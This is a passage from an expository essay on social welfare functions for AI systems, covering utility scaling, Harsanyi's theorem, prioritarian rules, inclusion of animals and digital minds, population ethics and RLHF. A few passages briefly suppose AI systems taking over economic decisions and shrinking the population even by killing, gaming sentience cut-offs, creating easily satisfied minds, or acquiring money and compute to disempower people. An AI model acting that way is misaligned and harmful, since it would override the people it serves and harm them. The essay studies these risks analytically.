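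Sen proved that the theorem still holds when the rule can use the spacing between each person's own utilities but can't compare utilities between people. Rankings omit this spacing, so Chloe's ranking is the same whether she values the quiet room at 10 or at 4.1. When the rule compares the concert with the quiet room, independence allows it to use only each person's utilities for those two options. Chloe's are 0 and 10, but since her unit is arbitrary, they could as well be 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. The rule can therefore use only the fact that she prefers the quiet room, which is already in her ranking.

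Chloe's rating for the class would be more informative, because it lies 0.4 of the way from her worst outcome to her best whatever unit and zero we choose. Under independence, however, the rule can't use that information here. A designer who wants something better than a dictatorship can therefore bring in real comparisons between people, or give up independence and use a person's other ratings to set the scale.

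### Setting everyone's worst to 0 and best to 1

The simplest way to use the other ratings is to give every person's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1:

scaled U = (U − worst) / (best − worst)

Scaling each person's utilities from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best resembles giving each person one vote. It needs no judgement about anyone's inner life, and people whose utilities differ only in the size of the unit get identical numbers. In the hall example, Ana and Ben each get 1 for the concert, 0.5 for the class and 0 for the quiet room, while Chloe gets 0, 0.4 and 1. The totals are 2.0 for the concert, 1.4 for the class and 1.0 for the quiet room, which reverses the order of the stipulated totals of 6, 8 and 12.

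Fixing each person's scale by their best and worst outcomes makes the result depend on outcomes that nobody would choose. Suppose the hall could also serve as a kennel, which would be worth −17 each to Ana and Ben, who live next door, and 0 to Chloe. Rescaling then puts the other uses near the top of Ana's and Ben's scales, at 1, 0.95 and 0.9. Chloe's numbers stay the same.

| Use of the hall | Total without the kennel option | Total with it |
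|---|---|---|
| A: concert | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: class | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| C: quiet room | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Kennel | – | 0 |

The quiet room now wins, although nobody wants the kennel and everyone's preferences among the other options are unchanged. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore influence the outcome.

The scale's endpoints may also represent different levels of welfare for different people. The Encyclopedia describes an objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who compares a modest person satisfied by cheap food with one whom only caviar satisfies. The scaling puts both at 1 when they get what they want, but it is not obviously fair to treat them as equally well off. The same problem arises with people who have learned to want little because little was available.

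Asking people to rate outcomes on a shared scale doesn't make their ratings comparable. Berdoz and Wattenhofer note this about their own method, in which everyone reports utilities between the same two bounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about letter grades. Some people grade more harshly than others, so one person's B may be higher praise than another's A.

### Giving everyone the same variance

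Sen himself objected that other methods look just as fair as 0-to-1 scaling. For example, a designer could set each person's worst outcome to 0 and scale that person's utilities to sum to 1 across all outcomes. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that some methods are better than others, judging them by how well they give everyone "equal say". The paper is mainly about how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories against each other, but the mathematics is the same.

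They object that Sen's alternative gives different influence to people whose utility functions are mirror images. Suppose one person finds nearly everything good and a few things terrible, and another finds nearly everything bad and a few things wonderful. One person's utility function is the other's turned upside down, so the two should presumably have the same influence.

The 0-to-1 method handles that pair correctly but ignores everything between the endpoints. One person might find every outcome either fine or dreadful, while another finds almost every outcome middling apart from two rare extremes. Nearly every decision that matters to the first person can then change their score by a full point, while those that matter to the second usually change theirs by only a tiny fraction of a point. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give an example with moral theories instead of people, in which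 a strict prohibition on lying, believed with 1% confidence, overrules a form of utilitarianism believed with 99% confidence, even when a lie would save a family from a murderer.

They prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how far a person's utilities spread around their average. The system subtracts the person's average and divides by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

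scaled U = (U − mean) / standard deviation

They argue that a person's influence on a total should depend on how far that person's utilities are from indifference, since someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has no influence. Treat the utilities as the coordinates of a point, with one coordinate for each outcome. The straight-line distance from that point to the nearest indifferent one is proportional to the standard deviation of the utilities, so equal distance means equal variance. They accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure, and other definitions of distance support other methods, including the 0-to-1 one. A second argument, based on how much each party would gain from a little extra weight, also supports variance on what they consider its most natural assumptions, but their conclusion is tentative.

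In the hall, Ana's and Ben's utilities have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.816, and Chloe's have a mean of 4.67 and a standard deviation of 4.11. Both methods give the same winner:

| Use of the hall | Stipulated total | 0-to-1: Ana + Ben + Chloe | Equal variance: Ana + Ben + Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: concert | 6 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.0 | 1.225 + 1.225 − 1.136 ≈ 1.31 |
| B: class | 8 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0 + 0 − 0.162 ≈ −0.16 |
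| C: quiet room | 12 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.0 | −1.225 − 1.225 + 1.298 ≈ −1.15 |

These calculations scale people's utilities over only the three uses of the hall. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this the narrow version of a method, and they reject it. They prove that every narrow version can produce cycles across decisions, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. With 0-to-1 scaling and only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the method becomes a majority vote, which can produce such cycles. A narrow version also treats every decision as equally important to everyone.

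The broad version scales each person's utilities over all the decisions they might face. If Chloe's utilities over everything spread about as widely as Ana's and Ben's, this scaling keeps the three people's utilities for the hall in proportion to one another, and the quiet room wins. Chloe's strong feelings about the hall count because she feels less strongly about other things. The broad version is a large improvement, but the system needs information about how each person would rate the whole range of possible outcomes and how likely each choice is to arise. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that it would be much harder to use and answer that they are offering a standard of what is correct rather than a method for making decisions, but a designer needs both.

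Scaling utilities only to measure how far preferences differ is less ambitious and avoids the controversy. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) does this for a person and the AI agent acting for them. Its method makes two utility functions identical exactly when they represent the same preferences, so it can detect agreement without implying that the person and the agent gain equally from anything.

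### Chloe's intensity and utility monsters

The narrow methods choose the concert because they discard the size of Chloe's stake. Her scaled numbers would be the same if her row were 0, 0.04 and 0.1, or 0, 400 and 1,000. The 0-to-1 method gives her numbers a fifth of the weight of Ana's and Ben's. Whether this is a fault depends on what the scaling is for, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three possible purposes.

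The scaling might be a claim about how strong people's preferences are. That claim is false in the hall example, because we stipulated that Chloe has more at stake. A designer who cares about total welfare should therefore regard the concert as a mistake, and it would be a much worse one if Ana and Ben wanted music and Chloe needed the room to recover from surgery.

Fairness might instead require equal scaling, however strong each person's preferences really are. Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains so much more from everything than other people do that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. If Chloe's stake in every decision were a thousand times Ana's, Chloe would decide nearly everything under a plain sum. Equal scaling limits what any one person can claim. This defence works better for people than for moral theories, because a theory can't be treated unfairly.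 But the goal is then no longer to maximise total welfare, and a designer who adopts this defence should say so.

Lastly, there might be no fact about whose preferences are stronger. In that case, the scaling discards nothing and is simply a reasonable basis for agreement, but our stipulation about Chloe would be meaningless.

Scaling also has a practical defence, which is that it makes it useless to exaggerate every rating by the same factor, as Ana could gain by doing under the plain sum. But people can still distort the pattern of their ratings. Under the 0-to-1 method, if Chloe claimed to like the class as much as the quiet room, the class's total would rise from 1.4 to 2.0, level with the concert, and she might get the class instead of her least favourite use. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on the variance work, reports the general result that no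 scaling method is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

### Imagining being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing people directly through *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another, taking on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. For example, a judge might compare being Ana at the concert with being Chloe in the quiet room. If the judge's extended preferences meet the four conditions for a utility function, a single function assigns a utility to every combination of person and outcome, with the same zero and unit for everyone.

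Suppose the judge has a 5/6 chance of turning out to be Ana and a 1/6 chance of turning out to be Chloe, and is indifferent between the concert and the quiet room. Then

5/6 × (Ana's gain from the concert) = 1/6 × (Chloe's gain from the quiet room)

so Chloe's gain is five times Ana's. This matches the stipulated figures of 10 and 2. The method captures what people seem to do when they try to put themselves in someone else's place, and it gives full comparability.

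But judges may disagree. Harsanyi thought that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone, so people who knew enough about those laws, and about what made Ana and Chloe who they are, would have the same extended preferences. However, a judge would learn from this only what each life is like. Two judges who agree on every fact about a contented monk and an anxious novelist may still disagree about which it is better to be, because they disagree about what makes a life go well. The designer must therefore either have settled that question already or choose whose extended preferences to use.

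### Money, small differences and brain signals

Economists often measure gains by *willingness to pay*, the most a person would give up to get something. Suppose Ana and Ben would each pay £100 to have the concert instead of the quiet room, and Chloe would pay £50 to have the quiet room instead. The concert wins by a total of £200 to £50. But Chloe may offer less because she has less money. If an extra pound is worth ten times as much to her as to Ana or Ben, a designer can multiply her £50 by a *distributional weight* of 10, and the quiet room wins by 500 to 200.

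Without the weights, the method assumes that a pound is worth the same to everyone. Korinek and Balwit point out that if each person's utility rises linearly with consumption, a utilitarian objective is simply total consumption, and a system that maximises it ignores who gets what. Adding the weights makes the method much fairer, but they are themselves interpersonal comparisons. A common assumption is that utility is the logarithm of income, which makes a pound worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. This is a sensible average, but it gives a healthy person and a severely ill person with the same income the same weight, and it offers no way to count a baby or a dog.

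Another approach, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, counts *just-noticeable differences*. Each person's smallest detectable improvement counts as one unit. If Chloe can distinguish ten steps between the concert and the quiet room and Ana can distinguish only two, Chloe has five times as much at stake by this measure. The method gives a natural unit that experimenters could try to measure. But people can detect differences they care little about. A professional wine taster may distinguish twenty grades of wine and care little which one she drinks, while a thirsty person may distinguish only having water from not having it and care a great deal.

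A designer might also estimate intensity from the strength of a brain response, how long someone will queue, or how quickly they choose. Human brains are similar enough that a much stronger pain response in Chloe than in Ana is some evidence that Chloe is in more pain. Researchers can calibrate a scanner against one person's reports and choices at different times, but they can't establish that a reading of 0.8 means the same in two people without already knowing how those people's feelings compare. Queuing has the same problem as money, since giving up an hour is harder for some people than for others. The evidence from brain responses is also weaker for a dog, and weaker still for an octopus, because their brains are less similar to ours.

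### Whether the comparisons are facts

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction than another. People can observe what others choose and say, but they can't measure what is in their minds. Robbins didn't object to such comparisons, but he thought they were value judgements that no one should present as science.

*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) rejects his standard of evidence. It traces economists' neglect of richer information about utility to a positivist-inspired criterion that a concept is meaningful only if choices can reveal it. It argues that this also led economists to see Arrow's theorem as a disturbing paradox and to give up on a promising field. This reply convincingly answers the claim that comparisons are meaningless. Nobody directly observes another person's pain, but it would be absurd to doubt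 that someone with a broken leg is worse off than someone with an itch. The reply helps less with close cases, where no one knows what evidence would settle the comparison.

How far Robbins was right also depends on what welfare is. The Encyclopedia notes that comparisons are hardest to justify if welfare is pleasure, because no one can feel another person's pleasure. They are easier to justify if welfare consists of objective goods. An observer can establish that Chloe has fewer friends or worse health than Ana, though someone still has to decide how much each good matters. The designer's choice of a theory of welfare therefore partly settles how well comparisons can be justified.

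Even if every comparison is a value judgement, a designer can't stay neutral by refusing to make one. A system could act only when everyone agrees, and Korinek and Balwit suggest that where a society's preferences conflict, AI systems should follow only the part of its ranking on which people generally agree. This works for many important matters, such as saving lives. But in the hall example, Ana and Ben rank the three uses in the opposite order to Chloe, so agreement rules out none of them, and whatever the system does with the hall will favour someone.

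The comparisons don't need to be exact, either. Let k be the number by which the designer should multiply Chloe's stipulated utilities to put them on the same scale as Ana's and Ben's. The totals are then

A = 6, B = 4 + 4k, C = 2 + 10k

and the quiet room has the highest total whenever k is above 0.4. A designer who believes that Chloe's true stake is somewhere between half and twice the stipulated figures can choose the quiet room without settling the matter further. Sen called this *partial comparability*. It leaves some decisions open, but far fewer than a refusal to compare would.

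## Choosing how to combine welfare and whom to include

The quiet room has the highest total even if Chloe's true stake is only half of what we stipulated, but that is a reason to choose it only if adding is the right way to combine people's welfare. Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on everyone, but didn't explain why. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill and Sidgwick also took adding for granted, and that Harsanyi finally gave compelling arguments for it.

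### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum from premises that don't mention adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them for a fixed population, roughly as follows:

- *Individual rationality*: for each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person meets the conditions for having a utility function.
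- *Social rationality*: the ranking of gambles by how good they are overall meets the same conditions.
- *Unanimity*: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Given these premises, the overall value of an outcome o is

V(o) = a₁ · U₁(o) + a₂ · U₂(o) + … + aₙ · Uₙ(o)

where each U is one person's utility function and each weight a is positive.

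The proof starts from unanimity, which implies that two gambles are equally good overall if they give everyone the same expected utilities. Overall value therefore depends only on each person's expected utility. If a fair coin decides between any two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities for the two gambles, and by social rationality the overall value is halfway too. A function that has this property for every such mixture can't curve, so it must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect how gambles rank.

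Suppose the figures for the hall are utilities of this kind, and the system tosses a fair coin between the concert and the quiet room. Ana and Ben each expect 2 from the toss, the same as from the class, and Chloe expects 5, compared with 4 from the class. By unanimity, the toss is better than the class. The value of the toss is the average of the values of the concert and the quiet room, so at least one of those must also be better than the class, and no set of weights can put the class first. Many people would see the class as the fair compromise, and a designer who agrees has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

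The theorem does not determine the weights. The quiet room has a higher weighted total than the concert, 12 to 6, if Chloe's weight is 1, like Ana's and Ben's, but a lower one, 3 to 6, if her weight is 0.1. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi therefore established at most weighted utilitarianism. Adding the premise that it makes no difference who gets which level of welfare leads to equal weights, but the designer can apply that premise only after putting everyone's utilities on a common scale.

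The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to sell the hall, Ana because she is sure the buyer will open a music venue and Ben because he is sure the buyer will open a gym. Each would hate what the other expects. They agree on the sale, but at least one of them is wrong about the buyer. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that a rule can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the facts are known if the probabilities are given, but generally not if people form their own. A designer can avoid the conflict by combining people's utilities with the system's own probabilities, though the system will then sometimes block a plan that everyone supports.

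Harsanyi also gave a second argument for adding. Suppose someone chooses for a society and has an equal chance of turning out to be any of its members. If they maximised expected utility, they would pick the option with the highest average. The averages are 4 for the quiet room, 2.67 for the class and 2 for the concert, so they would pick the quiet room. Rawls used a similar thought experiment and concluded that the chooser would consider only the worst position. This is a very cautious way to handle risk, since it ignores how likely the worst position is.

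### Fair chances and the meaning of utility

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to social rationality. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine that Ana and Ben need equally. Giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben are equally good, so social rationality implies that tossing a coin for it is just as good as either. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both of them a chance. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) traces a line of criticism from Diamond to Sen.

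When options have equal total welfare, the system can toss a coin to choose between them without losing any welfare. But if fair chances make an option better, they should be worth a small sacrifice, such as a delay that makes a medicine slightly less effective. One reply is that being passed over without a chance is itself bad for a person, so a full description of the outcome should include that harm. The total can then favour the coin toss despite the delay. This reply is consistent with the theorem, but it requires the designer to estimate how bad unfair treatment is for people.

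In a 1975 article, Harsanyi answered his critics by arguing that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality. There is a good argument for his side. Suppose the system tosses the coin and Ana wins. If it ranks a toss above giving her the medicine, it has a reason to toss again, and it will have the same reason after every toss. To stop, it has to take into account that Ben has already had his chance, as proposed in the reply about full descriptions.

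Sen's other objection was that the theorem may not be about welfare. Suppose welfare has a scale of its own, and getting 4 units for sure is as good for Ana as an even chance of 0 or 16. Her utilities for 0, 4 and 16 units can then be their square roots, 0, 2 and 4. If everyone is like Ana and has equal weight, Harsanyi's formula adds square roots of welfare. Giving two people 5 units each then scores about 4.5, while giving one person 16 and the other 0 scores 4. The formula therefore ranks the equal outcome higher, although it contains only 10 units of welfare and the unequal one contains 16. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report Sen's verdict that the theorem is "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense".

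Harsanyi thought that if a planner uses these utilities to represent people's interests in every decision, refusing to call them welfare only disguises the planner's utilitarianism. Greaves defends him on different grounds. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain to be twice as large as another for the same person, so words like "well-being" could refer to several scales and Harsanyi was entitled to choose one.

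This argument is convincing for a desire theory, which has no obvious way to measure how much someone wants a thing other than by what they would risk to get it. It is less convincing for Bentham's hedonism, in which intensity and duration already provide a scale. Two designers who both call themselves utilitarians may therefore build systems that act differently if one adds up measurements of pleasure and the other adds up utilities inferred from choices.

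### From the sum to the worst-off person

The main alternatives to adding up people's welfare give more weight to those who are worse off. Below, w is a person's welfare on a common scale.

- *Prioritarian*: Σ f(wᵢ), where f rises more and more slowly, as a square root does. A gain matters more the worse off the person who gets it.
- *Nash product*: w₁ · w₂ · … · wₙ, named after the mathematician John Nash. Equal percentage gains count equally, so doubling one person's welfare exactly makes up for halving another's.
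- *Maximin*: the smallest wᵢ. No gain to better-off people can justify leaving the worst-off person worse off than necessary.

A single formula, the isoelastic family, connects these rules to the sum:

W = Σ wᵢ^(1−η) / (1 − η), or Σ log wᵢ when η = 1

The number η sets how much priority the worse off get. At 0 the formula is the sum, and at 1 it ranks options as the Nash product does. As η grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use an equivalent form, a power mean, as the reward for an AI system that governs a society. The mean is easy to interpret because it gives the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it. For the hall, the levels are:

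| η | Rule | A: concert | B: class | C: quiet room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum | 2.00 | 2.67 | 4.00 | C |
| 0.5 | Prioritarian, with square roots | 1.33 | 2.59 | 2.96 | C |
| 1 | Nash product | 0 | 2.52 | 2.15 | B |
| 2 | Prioritarian, with stronger priority | 0 | 2.40 | 1.43 | B |
| No limit | Maximin | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | B |

The products are 0, 16 and 10. The choice changes from the quiet room to the class at an η of about 0.72, and the facts about Ana, Ben and Chloe don't determine whether a designer should set η above or below that value.

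Unlike the others, the Nash product doesn't require anyone to compare Chloe's units with Ana's. If the system multiplies all of Chloe's figures by 5, all three products grow fivefold and their order stays the same. But the product depends heavily on where zero is. If the system adds 5 to each of Chloe's figures, the products become 45, 36 and 15, so the concert wins. The product also makes no sense when welfare is negative, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

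A designer who uses the Nash product must also decide how to score the coin toss between the concert and the quiet room. If the system averages the two products, the toss scores 5 and loses to the class, even though the toss is better for Chloe and worse for nobody. If the system instead multiplies people's expected welfare, the toss scores 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 and beats the class. But if the coin then lands on the concert, the product is 0 and the class scores higher. The system must therefore either reject a toss that Chloe prefers and nobody opposes, or commit to the coin's result even if the class then scores higher. The sum has neither problem, which is the best argument for it.

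Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example that favours maximin and the Nash product over the sum. Half of a population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Each option averages ½, so the sum ranks all three equally, while maximin and the Nash product both rank the middle option highest. On Harsanyi's view, the middle option is exactly as good as a coin toss between the extremes, since everyone expects ½ either way. Anyone who thinks it matters that no group ends up with nothing will disagree. Zhong and colleagues note that Bakker and others already used such formulas, isoelastic functions, in 2022 to fine-tune language models towards answers that people with different views could accept.

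### Small minorities and expensive needs

Two invented cases show further differences between the rules. In the first, a policy would raise the welfare of a million people from 10 to 10.001 each and reduce the welfare of fifty others from 10 to 1 each. In the second, a clinic can either raise one very ill patient from 1 to 2 or spend the same money raising ten healthier people from 10 to 10.5 each.

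| Rule | Policy: gains against losses | Clinic: patient against the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,000 against 450: adopt it | 1 against 5: help the ten |
| Square roots | 158 against 108: adopt it | 0.41 against 0.78: help the ten |
| Nash product, in logarithms | 100 against 115: reject it | 0.69 against 0.49: treat the patient |
| Maximin | The lowest level falls: reject it | The lowest level rises: treat the patient |

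The Nash product's protection is limited. An AI maximizing it would adopt the policy if 1.2 million people gained, and would help the healthier people at the clinic instead of the patient if there were fifteen of them. Every finite η has such a limit. Maximin has none, so an AI using it would spend the whole budget to raise the patient from 1 to 1.01, even if that brought everyone else down from 10 to 2.

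Giving priority to the worse off doesn't always protect minorities. In the hall example, Chloe is the minority. Maximizing the sum of welfare gives her the quiet room she wants, but maximin doesn't, because that room would leave Ana and Ben with very little. A designer who promises to protect minorities should know whether they mean minorities with strong interests, who do well under the sum, or minorities who are badly off, who do well under maximin.

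### Animals and digital minds

All of these formulas require someone to choose which individuals to include. One influential answer is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, a superintelligent system would do what humanity would agree it wanted if people knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect. The system would work this out from detailed models of people's minds. In the standard version, it would model only humans alive now.

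In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes including all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. The system would also model animals and any sentient digital minds, and extrapolate what they would want. Moret compares leaving them out to extrapolating only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built the system. These people might come to care about everyone else after enough reflection, but few of those left out would want to rely on that. Animals would have to rely on humans in the same way under the standard proposal, which includes only humans, and Moret cites factory farming as evidence that this may go badly for them. The stakes could be much larger in future, because a civilisation that spread through space might create enormous numbers of wild animals or simulated minds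 that suffer.

There are several arguments for a human-only base, most of which Moret takes from Yudkowsky. If animals matter, people who knew more would realize it, and the system would then protect animals. Stuart Russell adds that many people already care about animals, so the system would count animals indirectly. Nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel or predator would want, so including animals could have results that people would hate. Most people have not agreed to share control with other species, and programmers who decided this for them would be imposing their own values. Including only humans is also simpler.

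Moret answers that simplicity can't settle whom to include, since extrapolating one person would be simpler still. Yudkowsky thinks it would be unfair to leave out humans who have no say in the decision, such as children. Moret replies that animals have no say either, and that the system's actions affect them too. Moret also argues that even if predators' wishes did favor cruelty, the wishes of their potential victims would outweigh them. These replies show that animals' interests should count directly, but not that the system should extrapolate animals' wishes. A squirrel that could reflect on its values would be so unlike a squirrel that its opinions might be a poor guide to what is good for the original. A designer can avoid this problem by making welfare the objective, because the system then needs to estimate only how well the squirrel's life goes.

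Moret also sees a danger in counting future beings too early. If the system served everyone who would exist after its actions, it could create vast numbers of easily satisfied digital minds and then satisfy them. Under Moret's rule, the system serves those who exist now and adds others once they exist. Present individuals would foresee the effect of adding easily satisfied minds and refuse to create them. This helps only if present individuals agree, because a faction that wanted more influence would have a reason to create minds that shared its wishes.

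Despite the argument for inclusion, Moret isn't sure anyone should try it in practice. A system that almost worked might create many digital minds and fail to detect their suffering, and a political backlash could leave animals worse off than under the standard proposal.

### Weights when nobody is sure who can suffer

Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because some chance of harm is worse than none. A designer who adds up welfare can take the size of the chance into account:

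W = Σ pᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that individual i is sentient. If it is sentient, wᵢ is its welfare on its own scale, and the *moral weight* mᵢ converts that welfare to the human scale. If a shrimp has a 0.4 chance of being sentient and a weight of 0.01, each shrimp counts for 0.004 of a human, and a farm of a million counts for 4,000 humans. These numbers are invented, but large populations can matter a great deal even at small weights. A trillion copies of a program would count for a million humans if each had a one-in-a-million probability of being sentient and a weight of 1. A designer who finds this absurd could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but a system could exploit any cut-off by assigning its programs probabilities just below it.

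The result of averaging over uncertain weights also depends on whose welfare is used as the unit. Suppose a pig's welfare is equally likely to count for a tenth as much as a human's or for just as much. In human units, the pig's expected weight is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. In pig units, a human's expected weight is (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, which makes a pig worth 0.18 of a human. The two results differ by a factor of three, even though they use the same beliefs. The designer has to decide whose scale to hold fixed, and this is another interpersonal comparison that the evidence doesn't settle.

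The effect of adding a being to the list also depends on the formula. Under the sum, a mistake about one mouse has little effect. Under maximin, if one mouse in the city has a worse life than anyone else, the system should focus entirely on helping that mouse. Maximin also has no natural place for pᵢ, so a being that might be sentient either controls the whole decision or doesn't count. With a prioritarian rule, the designer must decide whether an insect with a good life is "badly off" because its welfare can never be high. If it is, insects get priority over nearly all humans.

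### Deciding who will exist

When the population is fixed, total and average welfare rank outcomes the same way, because the average is the total divided by a constant. They can rank outcomes differently once a system can influence the size of the population. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI system that has taken over the main decisions in the economy. If it maximised total welfare, it would aim for the largest possible population with lives barely worth living, which Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. If it maximised average welfare, it would prefer a small population, and Growiec and Prettner point out that its methods for achieving this could range from birth control to killing.

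Their general formula has one setting for aversion to inequality and another for how much population size counts. Leaving inequality aside, the idea is

score = N^ν × average welfare

where N is the number of people. At ν = 1 this is the total, and at ν = 0 it is the average. Compare 100 people at 10 with 10,000 people at 0.5. The total favours the larger population by 5,000 to 1,000, and the average favours the smaller one by 10 to 0.5. At ν = 0.5 the smaller population wins by 100 to 50, which looks like a sensible compromise. But a million people at 0.5 would score 500. Any ν above zero leads to the repugnant conclusion eventually.

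The average view rewards killing only if the system averages over the people alive at each moment, as in Hibbard's example, where the average rises when an unhappy person dies. If the system instead averages lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives, killing people shortens their lives without removing them from the average, so the incentive to kill them disappears. But the average view can still favor creating one person in agony over creating many people with positive welfare. If 100 people have a lifetime welfare of 10, adding another 100 people at 5 reduces the average to 7.5, while adding one person at −100 reduces it only to 8.9.

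The total view avoids this, and *dominance* arguments support it. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives it from weaker assumptions about risk than Harsanyi's, together with some other axioms. The main requirement for society is that one policy is better than another if it turns out better whatever happens. The main requirement for individuals is that one gamble is better than another if it gives a higher chance of reaching each level of welfare. The individual requirement applies only to people who are certain to exist, so the argument doesn't require comparing a person's life with not existing.

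However, the total view requires a meaningful zero on the welfare scale, the level above which a life is worth creating. Adding 1 to everyone's welfare score doesn't change how a system ranks its options if the population is fixed. But if the population can vary, it makes each additional person count for 1 more, which might lead the system to create a billion more people. The designer has to decide where zero is, because it can't be inferred from people's choices among gambles or their star ratings.

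### Why no ranking of populations satisfies everyone

Other formulas avoid the repugnant conclusion, but philosophers have proved that every complete ranking of populations has some consequence that most people find unacceptable. The best-known results are by Gustaf Arrhenius. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents one in which four conditions together produce a cycle. The cycle starts with 100 people who all have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100.

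1. Raise them to 101 and add a large number of people at 1. This harms nobody and adds only lives worth living, so the result is at least as good.
2. Replace this unequal population with an equal one of the same size, in which everyone is at 2. If enough people were at 1, the gain to so many of the worst off makes the result at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. The result is better.
4. Compare this huge population at 3 with the original 100 people. Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, and if the 100 are such a population, they are at least as good as the huge one.

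The first three conditions together rank the huge population above the original, but the fourth rules this out, so a complete and transitive ranking has to violate at least one of them. The total view rejects the fourth, and the average view rejects the first.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective function that ranks every pair of outcomes. He argues that learning the function from people doesn't help, because any complete ranking learned this way must still violate a condition. He also thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, while there is no agreement on which one to accept.

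He would make the system uncertain instead. In one version, it can judge that one outcome is not better than, worse than or equal to another. At least two steps of the cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the other three would determine it. In another version, the system gives a probability to each answer. Every possible ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 25% or more (1/n or more with n conditions). Such a system could act when one option is clearly more likely to be best and otherwise ask a person.

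A defender of objective functions can reply that the theorem is about our moral convictions and would also apply to a wise human ruler. If the four conditions contradict each other, at least one is false, and being uncertain about all four doesn't make them compatible. The system also has to act while it is uncertain, and even waiting for supervision affects who is born. A rule for uncertain cases therefore either amounts to a ranking in practice or lets the system move around the cycle one step at a time.

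Uncertainty about the right ranking doesn't rule out an objective either. Dewey's value learner is uncertain among many utility functions and still maximises a single number, their probability-weighted average. Eckersley answers that no exchange rate between total and average welfare makes sense, because a rate that looks reasonable for today's population lets one far outweigh the other in a much larger population. This difficulty is real, and it is the main point of disagreement. If the theories can be put on one scale, the system can be as uncertain as Eckersley wants and still have an objective; otherwise, it needs some other rule for weighing them.

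Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower people, and that those with uncertain objectives won't unless people threaten a wide range of objectives. But money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so a system unsure which population is best could still try to acquire as much of both as possible.

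His practical advice holds up better against these replies than his conclusion about objective functions. The cycle involves populations of different sizes, so it gives a designer no reason to avoid a complete ranking for choices like the use of the hall. A system should leave to people any choice that would greatly change how many people, animals or digital minds exist, because the main theories have opposite implications for such choices and mistakes may be permanent. The system will still need a population estimate for every hospital budget and housing plan it works on, and its designers will have to assign a provisional value to the lives those plans add or prevent.

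## What training on pooled human feedback maximises

Developers who train language models on human feedback combine many people's preferences, usually without choosing a social welfare function. Their standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns everyone's judgements into one score for each answer. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this kind of training can follow a particular voting rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral. A short derivation identifies the rule, which does not add up people's welfare.

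### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has four steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
3. The developer pools these choices and fits a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

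The third step normally uses the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the model predicts that an annotator will prefer y to another answer z with probability

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is the noisy-choice formula that described Ana and her tea, except that r is no longer any one person's utility function. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call its owner a "mythical user". The developer picks the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

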